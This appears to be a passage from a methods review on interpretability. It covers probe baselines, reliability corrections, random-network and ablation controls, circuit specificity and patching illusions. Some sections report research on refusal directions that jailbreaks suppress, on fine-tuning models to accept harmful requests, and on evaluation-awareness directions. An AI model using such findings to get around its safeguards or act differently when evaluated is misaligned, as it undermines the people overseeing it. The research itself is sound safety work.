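Garg also computed floors for four well-known probing results, using only the text that the models had received. The outcome was mixed:

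- **Places.** Probes on Llama-2, an openly available model from Meta, predict the coordinates of places around the world. Counts of short letter sequences in the place names reach an R² of 0.61, yet the probes recover 63 to 77 percent of the headroom above that. Within New York City the floor is 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 and 0.36, so they show little beyond the names.
- **Users.** Probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. A classifier that only counts words in the conversation gets 92 to 98 percent.
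- **Truth.** On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, wording alone predicts truth with 97 to 99 percent accuracy. A text classifier trained on those statements falls to chance on Spanish–English translations, whereas the published probes reach 97 percent.
- **Othello.** For a network that learned the board game from lists of moves, knowing who placed each disc, and ignoring all later flips, gives 80 percent accuracy on the colour of each square. A linear probe for black and white gets 74. When the probe looks for "mine" and "theirs" instead, it gets 99, against a floor of 81.

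The black-and-white Othello probe does not beat a baseline that describes the moves but leaves out the rule the network was supposed to have learned. Its accuracy would have looked respectable if compared only with the chance level of 46 percent.

### How much do activations add?

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran the full test on error detection. Their baseline combined five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, the answer's length and format, its text, signals from generation (such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers), and the prompt. They then added the activations from a layer 70 percent of the way through the network. They scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In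 one task, the models had to recall identifier codes from cybersecurity catalogues, and the other task was multiple choice.

| | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

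Activations alone do best on the recall task, where they add the least to the baseline. A paper that reported only the second column would have highlighted the wrong task. But the gains differ partly because the baseline left more room for improvement on some tasks than on others. As a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, the four gains are much more even, at about 14, 14, 16 and 24 percent.

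The gain also shrinks when the baseline improves. Llama's multiple-choice answers usually include an explanation, but the baseline at first used only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the whole response, the baseline score rose to 0.7689 and the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387, so about a third of what the activations seemed to add was already in the visible response.

Other recent tests had similar results. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline, a gain within the variation between test folds. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in a model's reasoning add little across questions once the baseline includes each question's difficulty. But they still distinguished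 right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found a clearer improvement. Adding a compressed version of the activations to standard methods for filling in missing statistics improved the results in every dataset.

### A noisy baseline leaves room for a duplicate

Even a solid gain in prediction does not prove that the new measure picks up something the old one does not. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, explain why with an example about ice cream. On hot days people buy more ice cream, and more people die in swimming pools. If we control for temperature, ice cream sales predict nothing further. But if we have only people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, controlling for them removes only part of the effect of temperature,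 and ice cream sales pick up some of the rest. In 10,000 simulations of 120 days each, sales remained a significant predictor of deaths 92 percent of the time.

Readouts of a language model can mislead in just this way. Let T be a single quantity inside a model, such as how unsure it is, and let T correlate 0.7 with some outcome. An old readout measures T with a reliability of 0.6 and a new readout measures the same T with a reliability of 0.9. Their errors are independent. Since noise shrinks a correlation by the square root of the reliability, we get

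old readout and outcome: 0.7 × √0.6 = 0.542, so R² = 0.294

new readout and outcome: 0.7 × √0.9 = 0.664, so R² = 0.441

old and new readout: √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.735

The formula for two predictors combines them:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) = (0.294 + 0.441 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.540) = 0.447

Adding the new readout raises the explained variance from 0.294 to 0.447. If the variables are normally distributed, this is a gain of about 0.18 bits per prompt in the terms of conditional probing. The gain would be statistically significant in any reasonably large sample, even though the old and new measures capture the same construct. After Spearman's correction for unreliability, the correlation between them is 0.735/√(0.6 × 0.9) = 1. Of the three verdicts, the one that fits the new readout is that it is a better measure of a known thing.

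We could not have learned this from the regression alone. If both readouts had a reliability of 0.95, the same three observed correlations would give the same gain. But the corrected correlation between the readouts would be 0.77, and we would have good reason to say they measure two constructs.

Another test is to make the old readout more reliable. Averaging six independent repeats of it would raise its reliability to 0.9, and the new readout would then add only 0.023 to the explained variance instead of 0.153. If the new readout measured a second construct, more of its contribution should remain.

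Reversing the order of the predictors is of limited help. In the example, adding the old readout to the new one raises R² by only 0.006. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in a real model. Activations just before the answer explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in the model's verbal confidence than a second measure, calibrated confidence, did. They also explained 45 points more of the variance in calibrated confidence than verbal confidence did. Neither measure added as much as 0.3 points to the activations. The paper infers that both measures derive from a rich internal representation through partly independent channels. But a single quantity would produce the same pattern if the activations captured it cleanly and both measures captured it with noise, so choosing between these explanations depends on how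 reliable the two measures are.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a researcher would wrongly find an independent contribution when using a threshold meant to limit such errors to 5 percent. In the table, "correlation" means both the link between the predictor and the control variable and the link between the control variable and the outcome.

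| Sample size | Correlation | Errors at reliability 0.4 | Errors at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

A large sample lets the analysis detect a small effect that a noisy control variable fails to remove. Psychologists rarely have 30,000 participants, but interpretability researchers can easily run that many prompts. The error is also common when someone argues that two measures are distinct because each predicts the outcome after controlling for the other. If two measures of one construct both have a reliability of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, this argument leads to the wrong conclusion more than 65 percent of the time with only 300 people.

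Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which represent each measure as an underlying quantity plus error and estimate the relations between the underlying quantities. They tested this on data from 604 people who had filled in two rival personality questionnaires. The questionnaires supposedly define extraversion, conscientiousness and openness in the same way. For these traits, they found many behaviours that both versions seemed to predict independently when they used ordinary regression, but almost none when they used structural equation models. When the reliability of a measure is unknown, they suggest running the analysis over a range of assumed values to see where the conclusion changes.

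### Estimating a readout's reliability

The correction requires estimates of the reliabilities. One method is to split the training data in half, fit the readout on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores on the same new prompts. A readout fitted on half the data is noisier than the full version. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this by estimating the full version's reliability as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. A correlation of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75.

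Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, split data in this way to test directions for sentiment in four models. They measured agreement as the cosine of the angle between the directions from the two halves. It ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English, from 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa, and from 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Probes could still classify Yoruba sentiment, even in the model with an agreement of 0.10, where a probe at the same layer was right 62.5 percent of the time. Accuracy above chance is therefore not evidence that a direction is reproducible. Two directions can also differ while giving similar scores, so the correction should use the correlation between scores rather than the cosine.

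Retraining from a different random seed takes less effort, but it only detects randomness in training. Many linear probes have a single best solution, so they would return nearly the same weights from any seed and give a reliability close to 1 however small the dataset. Combining different seeds with separate halves of the data is safer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained part-of-speech probes on two separate halves of about 88,000 words, with three seeds for each half. The paper computes a score from these probes, and the score's curves had a median rank correlation of 0.93 between the halves.

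A third method, which can be the harshest of the three, is to reword the prompts and measure again. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) re-examined directions that supposedly show whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. Different prompt formats made the signal appear in different models, and the original code did not record which format the researcher had used.

High reliability can also support a claim that two measures differ. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examined which exam questions models get wrong when irrelevant text precedes the questions. On one exam, the reliability of these error profiles was at least 0.75 for all eight models, so even a modest true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as 0.22 or more. The observed correlations were near zero, which noise can't explain. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth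 Direction*, made a similar correction for unreliability when comparing how 14 models arrange their directions for truth across categories of fact. The average agreement between models was 0.80 after the correction, which suggests the arrangements are similar but not identical.

### When errors are shared

Each of these estimates assumes that errors are independent, but in language models they often are not. The estimates count an error that recurs in every repeat as reliable variance. In one Yoruba case, Said and colleagues found a "sentiment" direction on which the two halves agreed at 0.94, but it was almost exactly the direction for sentence length, with an overlap of 0.997.

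In the worked example, suppose 30 percent of the old readout's variance comes from the prompt's format, and this effect recurs with each measurement. A split-half test would then put the old readout's reliability at 0.9 instead of 0.6. The corrected correlation with the new readout would drop from 1 to 0.82, so the two readouts could appear to measure different constructs when they measure the same one.

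Errors that two readouts share have the opposite effect and raise the correlation between them. Suppose two constructs correlate 0.6 and each has a readout with reliability 0.8. The readouts should correlate 0.48, which the formula corrects back to 0.6. But if half of each readout's error variance comes from the same effect of sentence length, the readouts correlate 0.58 and the corrected figure is 0.73. Said and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared directions from original Hausa and Yoruba texts with directions from the same texts after translation into English and back. In all 15 comparisons, the agreement was higher than the formula predicted from the two reliabilities, as one would expect when one set of texts derives from the other.

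No general formula can remove a shared error that nobody has identified. A researcher can vary, across the repeats, the features she suspects, such as length, format and author, and add those features to the baseline.

### Two concepts and three readouts

Campbell and Fiske's matrix is a good way to look for such shared effects. In this invented example, a team scores statements on whether the model treats them as false and whether it treats their subjects as unfamiliar. The team measures both concepts with the logit lens, a linear probe, and a new kind of direction. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between measures of the same concept are in bold.

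| | False, lens | Unfamiliar, lens | False, probe | Unfamiliar, probe | False, new | Unfamiliar, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, lens | (0.60) | | | | | |
| Unfamiliar, lens | 0.30 | (0.62) | | | | |
| False, probe | **0.55** | 0.21 | (0.80) | | | |
| Unfamiliar, probe | 0.23 | **0.52** | 0.44 | (0.78) | | |
| False, new | **0.35** | 0.13 | **0.39** | 0.16 | (0.80) | |
| Unfamiliar, new | 0.15 | **0.33** | 0.14 | **0.41** | 0.65 | (0.81) |

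The lens and the probe pass Campbell and Fiske's tests, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to measures of language models' capabilities. The two methods' scores for the same concept correlate at 0.55 for one concept and 0.52 for the other. Each method's scores for the two different concepts correlate less strongly, at 0.30 and 0.44.

The new direction for falsehood correlates 0.65 with the new direction for unfamiliarity, but at most 0.39 with the other measures of falsehood. Noise does not explain this, because correcting for it raises the 0.65 to 0.81 but the bold values for the new directions only to about 0.5. Something common to both new directions dominates their scores, and the activation norm would be the first thing to check. The new scores might well have improved a prediction of wrong answers, and a team that measured only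 one concept could not have noticed the problem.

### Random labels and random networks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task from its training labels, without relying much on the model. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. They drew these from the same 45 tags that the part-of-speech task uses. A probe can only learn the random tags by memorising them. The probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

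On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the real tags, at 97.3 percent, but it also got 92.8 percent of the random ones right. Its high score is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

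Later papers criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the word "love" always has the same tag in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a randomised model instead of a trained one. A probe's success at memorising depends partly on how easily the representation lets it identify the word, so selectivity is not a property of the probe alone.

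Researchers still use random-label controls, and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict success from a model's activations, but they could do this just by detecting the position each activation came from. The paper's control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

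The other control keeps the labels and randomizes the network. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. Some maps still looked plausible after they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the idea into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" responses using a standard analysis.

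The test runs the whole analysis on the trained network and again on B copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The paper applied this test to probes on BERT. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it, so a probe can still recover much of what can be learned from the words alone.

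What to randomize depends on the claim. In a test on place names with a small model, Pythia-160m, the paper kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone predicted a place's coordinates with an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained network's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographic information there. Randomizing the word vectors too would have made the information they already contained look like something the layers had added.

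Another comparison is with a random direction in a trained network, which sometimes scores about as well as the real one. In the study of evaluation awareness, a direction with no content reached between 70 and 116 percent of the published values. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, only three real directions scored more than two standard deviations above their baseline.

Comparisons with random labels or random networks cannot detect a relabeled measure. The entropy of a trained model's output would easily beat both controls, and would still do so under a new name.

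## When does an intervention show that two structures are distinct?

Researchers can also test a structure by changing it and observing the output, but an effect on behaviour does not by itself show that the structure is new. Many directions change what a model writes if its activations are pushed far enough along them. A proposed direction may also affect the output only because it overlaps with a known direction or influences it in a later layer.

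Joshi and colleagues use refusal, when a chat model declines a request, to show the limits of a single intervention. If replacing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism. To show that a structure is distinct, she has to compare her intervention with others.

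### Random directions of equal length

Suppose the team from the earlier invented example steers its model by adding a vector of length 30 along the hesitation direction to activations of length 100. It should also add 100 random vectors of length 30, one at a time, and count how many make the model hedge at least as much. If none do, the formula from the random-network test gives a p-value of about 0.01.

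Ablation needs more care because it removes however much of the direction an activation contains. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, an activation of length 100 typically extends about 100/√1,600, or 2.5, along a random direction. If it extends 30 along the hesitation direction, ablating hesitation changes the activation 12 times as much as ablating a random direction. A fair control would subtract 30 units of the random direction.

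Even then, random directions are a weak baseline, because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most, so a random vector consists mainly of directions the model barely uses. For a stricter comparison, the team can use the same method to build directions from prompts that differ in something else, such as formality, and scale them to the same length.

### Equal numbers of components

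Removing a tenth of a network does damage whichever tenth it is. When the structure is a set of heads or neurons, the control is therefore to remove equally many others of the same type. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds this into its score for the circuits that a discovery method finds for each task. The random set comes from outside the circuit and has the same mix of heads and feed-forward blocks:

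necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If accuracy falls from 80 percent to 60 percent without the random set and to 20 percent without the circuit, necessity is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. In five models, necessity was clearly positive for five of six tasks, including addition, but low for Boolean logic.

An intervention's effect also depends on the layer it targets. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) selected neurons with attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a network contributes to an output. Editing those neurons made models refuse requests involving hate and crime. Editing random neurons from the same layers did not, so the effect depended on the choice of neurons, not just their layer.

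The other simple baseline is to pick the components with the largest weights or activations. In the same paper, attribution was two to four orders of magnitude more accurate at identifying neurons the model could do without than selection by activation, weight size or chance. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) also found that choosing features by activation size was consistently worse than choosing them by attribution on both of its tasks.

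But outperforming magnitude shows little if magnitude is no better than chance. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which 30 percent of a Llama model's heads and feed-forward blocks to remove, then tested the model on yes-or-no questions. Before the removal, the model answered 75.5 percent of the questions correctly. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, was 11.

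| Selector | Type | Accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | conventional | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | circuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | circuit | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | circuit | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | circuit | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | control | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | circuit | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | conventional | 50.1% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | conventional | 50.1% | 13,000 |

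Three of the five circuit methods beat magnitude by a wide margin, but none beat Taylor, a standard method that uses gradients to estimate how much the model's loss would rise if a component were removed. A paper that compared its circuits only with magnitude and random sets would have reported that circuits succeeded. The table makes EAP-IG look better than it is, because its 57.1 percent is a share of the original accuracy. That corresponds to answering 43 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

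In fine-tuning, circuit-based selection had no advantage over random selection on average. Seth and colleagues trained only the 30 percent of the model that each selection method ranked highest. The best circuit-based selection reached 69.7 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for a random 30 percent. But across 16 combinations of selection method and model in the group's wider audit, circuit-based selection averaged 0.1 percentage points worse than random. Training only part of the model helped preserve its general language ability, but training a random part preserved it equally well.

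Success in explaining a behaviour didn't predict success in pruning either. A circuit is "faithful" if the model still behaves normally when researchers disable or overwrite everything outside the circuit. Across ten selectors in the pruning test, the correlation between faithfulness and the accuracy kept after pruning was −0.78. This result covers only one model and one task, and Seth and colleagues report that the sign changes between tasks in the wider audit. A high faithfulness score is therefore no substitute for testing a circuit in its intended use, though the result doesn't show that faithful circuits are bad for pruning in general.

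### Removing the part shared with the baseline

Random directions and components cannot show that a structure is a relabeled old one, and neither can the controls with random labels and random networks. The comparison has to include the old direction.

Let b be the established direction, perhaps one that tracks uncertainty, and v the new one. The part of v that b does not share is

v⊥ = v − [(v·b)/(b·b)] b

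In two dimensions, take b = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), which both have length 1. Then v·b = 0.6, so the shared part is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). The remainder v⊥ is (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8. Its dot product with b is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so steering along it leaves the score on b unchanged.

Now suppose that a push p changes some output, such as the log-odds that the model withdraws its answer, by g·p. The vector g describes what the later layers respond to. Here are two models with different g:

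| | g | Effect of v | Effect of v⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (6, 8) | 6 | 0 |
| Model 2 | (6, −2) | 6 | 4.8 |

Steering along v has the same effect in both models. In model 1, the later layers respond only to b, so steering along v works only to the extent that v overlaps with b. In model 2, most of the effect remains without b, so v has an effect beyond that of b.

The remainder is shorter than v, so researchers may want to scale it up to v's length for a fair comparison. This does no harm if the remainder's length is 0.8. But if v and b have a cosine of 0.99, its length is only 0.14, and rescaling multiplies it by seven. A small difference that may be mostly noise then becomes a large intervention. The random-direction control has to use interventions of the same size.

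The exact b is unknown, and noise in its estimate causes a further problem, much like the one Westfall and Yarkoni found in regression. Suppose v is the true baseline direction under a new name, and the estimate has a cosine of 0.9 with it. Projecting the estimate out of v leaves a remainder with 19 percent of the original effect in model 1, or 44 percent if the remainder is scaled up to v's full length. An estimate this noisy is quite ordinary. Two such estimates with independent errors would have a cosine of about 0.81 with each other, which is within the range Said and colleagues found for English sentiment directions. It is safer to estimate the baseline from several samples and remove every direction in the space the estimates span.

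### Clamping the baseline

Projection removes the overlap only in the layer where the researcher applies it. Later layers are nonlinear, so a push along v⊥ may still cause a change along b. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent under intervention and proposed a stricter criterion, "representational independence", that accounts for both linear and nonlinear effects.

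Clamping deals with these later effects by holding the baseline still while the new structure moves. The researcher first runs the model without steering and records the activation's component along b in each layer, c. She then steers along v and resets that component in every later layer:

h′ = h + (c − h·b) b

where b has length 1 and may differ from layer to layer. Suppose steering along hesitation raises the share of withdrawn answers from 10 to 40 percent, but only to 15 percent with uncertainty clamped. Then 25 of the 30 points depended on changes in uncertainty.

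If clamping b removes the whole effect of moving v, v may be b under another name, or it may be a separate cause that acts through b, as a thermostat warms a room by controlling the boiler. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can move b in the layer where she had moved v and check whether v changes. If moving v changes b but moving b does not change v, then v is probably a separate cause of b.

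### Double dissociation

The most convincing evidence comes from two interventions that each impair a function the other largely spares. Neurologists have long used such evidence to distinguish brain functions. For example, some patients understand speech but can hardly produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little.

Two ablations that impair different tasks are better evidence of distinct structures than either ablation alone. Suppose ablating a set of neurons, A, cuts a model's arithmetic accuracy from 90 to 40 percent and leaves its grammar intact. Grammar may not depend on A. Or both tasks may depend on one shared resource, and arithmetic may need more of it, so any moderate damage would harm arithmetic first. If ablating another set, B, ruins grammar and spares arithmetic, the shared resource can't explain both results, provided that having more of it never makes either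 task worse.

### Harmfulness and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a dissociation of this kind in chat models. Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction" that makes models decline requests, and often took it to represent harmfulness as well. This was a reasonable assumption because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

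The study therefore used the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. It recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the instruction. At each position it computed two reference clusters, one from refused harmful requests and one from accepted harmless requests, and checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to.

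| | End of instruction | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | closer to refused harmful | closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | closer to accepted harmless | closer to refused harmful |

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, and those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model then refused. A caption in the blog version raises the objection that the second grouping may still reflect harmfulness as the model judged it, because the model may have misjudged the harmful instructions it accepted and the harmless ones it refused.

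The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 its cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.1, so projecting out refusal would leave 99.5 percent of its length. This low cosine isn't decisive, because the two directions come from different positions as well as different concepts, and a model could represent one concept along different directions at different positions. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, trait and method vary together. Steering also failed to separate the directions at first, because adding either one made models refuse harmless requests.

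Zhao and colleagues separated the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction with a reply inversion task. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that the model had to use a word of agreement to judge a request harmful and a word of refusal to judge it harmless. When the request was for a cake recipe, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

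The unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself, because the refusal direction might just promote the word "No". Tests on harmful requests, where the normal answer is "Certainly", suggest that it does. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", as did subtracting the harmfulness direction. The two directions therefore can't be one quantity under two names, because adding either one pushes the model towards refusing an ordinary request, but on the inverted question they push the answer opposite ways.

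This differs slightly from a textbook double dissociation, in which each intervention leaves the other behaviour alone, because the harmfulness direction also causes refusals. That is expected if a model's assessment of harm affects whether it refuses. Two other results show refusal changing on its own. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

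The evidence that the two directions are distinct is stronger than the evidence for calling one of them "refusal". A reader commenting on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it, so if the refusal direction mostly produced "No", it had not caused an actual refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes what steering does, and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal. They added that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", steering gives mixed results, including some real refusals.

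Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harmfulness signal. In the Qwen2 model, it correctly classified 75 percent of prompts that use persuasion to get around safeguards, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained for this purpose. The result is useful in practice, but it doesn't test incremental validity over the refusal direction.

A later paper, *HARC* (2026), also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and introduces a fine-tuning method that couples them to make models safer. Harmfulness may not have a single direction, though. Zhao and colleagues found that its direction can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent.

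### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

The same reasoning applies to many tasks at once. If each task has its own circuit, ablating that circuit should harm the task more than ablating other tasks' circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls this difference in harm the specificity gap and measures it for circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward blocks, and for circuits made of single neurons. It also measures consistency, the share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task's common circuit. The figures below are for its main discovery method.

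| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components recur reliably across examples, but ablating another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own. Most of these circuits had passed the necessity test because they contain components that the model needs for nearly everything. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. A team that studied only addition could find such a circuit, show that ablating it does more damage than ablating random components, and wrongly conclude that it is specific to addition.

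Addition did have some components of its own. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared pairs of tasks and ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. For each of the remaining tasks, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

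Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific to a task, but so few neurons recur across examples that one circuit hardly describes the whole task. The paper suggests that circuits for different tasks may share components because one head or block carries many features, or because models reuse general-purpose mechanisms. If the second explanation is right, the shared components would be worth studying, but not as the circuit for one task.

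### One task, several circuits

Counting the parts that two structures share is an unreliable way to compare them, because the count depends heavily on the method used to find the parts. In the same study, two discovery methods produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23 (where 1 means identical), while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped at 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the list of parts more than the choice of task did.

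Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits in small transformers trained to predict the next step of a logical proof. They wrote the proof rules themselves so that differences between circuits could not come from changes in the task. One comparison was between an ordinary model and one trained with 75 percent of its weights held at zero. The two models' circuits had few connections in common, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance, but their ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped a great deal.

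Much of the agreement between the two models came from ties. When several heads have the same score, a program that breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the lowest-numbered head, will pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap of heads fell sharply. The first figure alone would have suggested that the two models shared a mechanism.

They also ablated the parts of the multi-step proof circuit that did not appear in the single-step circuits. In the sparse model, this reduced accuracy on multi-step proofs but left accuracy on single steps mostly intact. This is a one-way dissociation in which the harder task suffered. It may be impossible to impair the single steps while sparing multi-step proofs, because a model that can't do the single steps can't combine them.

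Behaviour doesn't identify a unique circuit either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as faithful if accuracy drops by no more than a small tolerance when the model runs on that circuit alone. It defines strong non-uniqueness as the case where two circuits both meet this standard and barely overlap. Seth and colleagues found a clear case in indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. One method's circuit was highly faithful, yet its 15 top-ranked components included none of the 15 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified as the circuit for this task. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, two attribution methods selected largely different neurons, and editing either set made models refuse.

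Two names for such circuits would correctly label two lists of parts, but both lists may be samples from one redundant mechanism. Faithfulness also doesn't establish which list is better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method, and in some pairs the more faithful circuit did worse on new examples. In one setting, it did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points in these misranked pairs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs, and that many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency.

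### The subspace-patching illusion

An intervention can also create an effect that the model never produces by itself. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from a run on prompt A into a run on prompt B. To test a single direction v of length 1, she copies only the component along it:

patched B = B + [(A − B)·v] v

Suppose a researcher runs a model on one prompt but replaces the activation's component along a direction v with its value from another prompt, A. If the output changes to match A, she may conclude that v carries the information that distinguishes the prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this conclusion can be wrong. The illusion requires v to combine a disconnected direction, which tracks the information but affects nothing later in the model, with a dormant direction, which can affect the output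 but normally stays almost constant.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 on all ordinary prompts. So A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0). Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference A − B is (2, 0), its component along v is √2, and the patched activation is

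(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has moved from 0 to 1, and the output can now switch to the plural. Yet the model never used either coordinate to make a verb agree with its subject. Patching the first alone doesn't change the output because later layers don't depend on it, and patching the second alone doesn't because its value is the same in both prompts. This can also happen in subspaces with many dimensions, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda think suitable weakly active directions are likely to exist in large activation spaces.

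In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the test may reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions that Makelov, Lange and Nanda observed in practice to the way those researchers trained and evaluated their subspaces. If they are right, finding a disconnected part in a direction is not enough to dismiss that direction. A researcher can still check whether patching pushes some coordinate outside the range it takes on ordinary prompts, as it does in the example.

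### Structures that always act together

Even with every control in place, an intervention may not show whether two structures are distinct. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, still does so when researchers ablate either A or B, and drops to 30 percent when they ablate both. A and B could be two mechanisms that can each do the task alone, or two parts of a single mechanism with spare capacity, and these results are consistent with both.

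Two properties are also hard to distinguish when they never vary separately. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If every change of topic in the data also changes the sentiment, a method that learns from those changes can't recover either property by itself. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently when someone brings a magnet near them.

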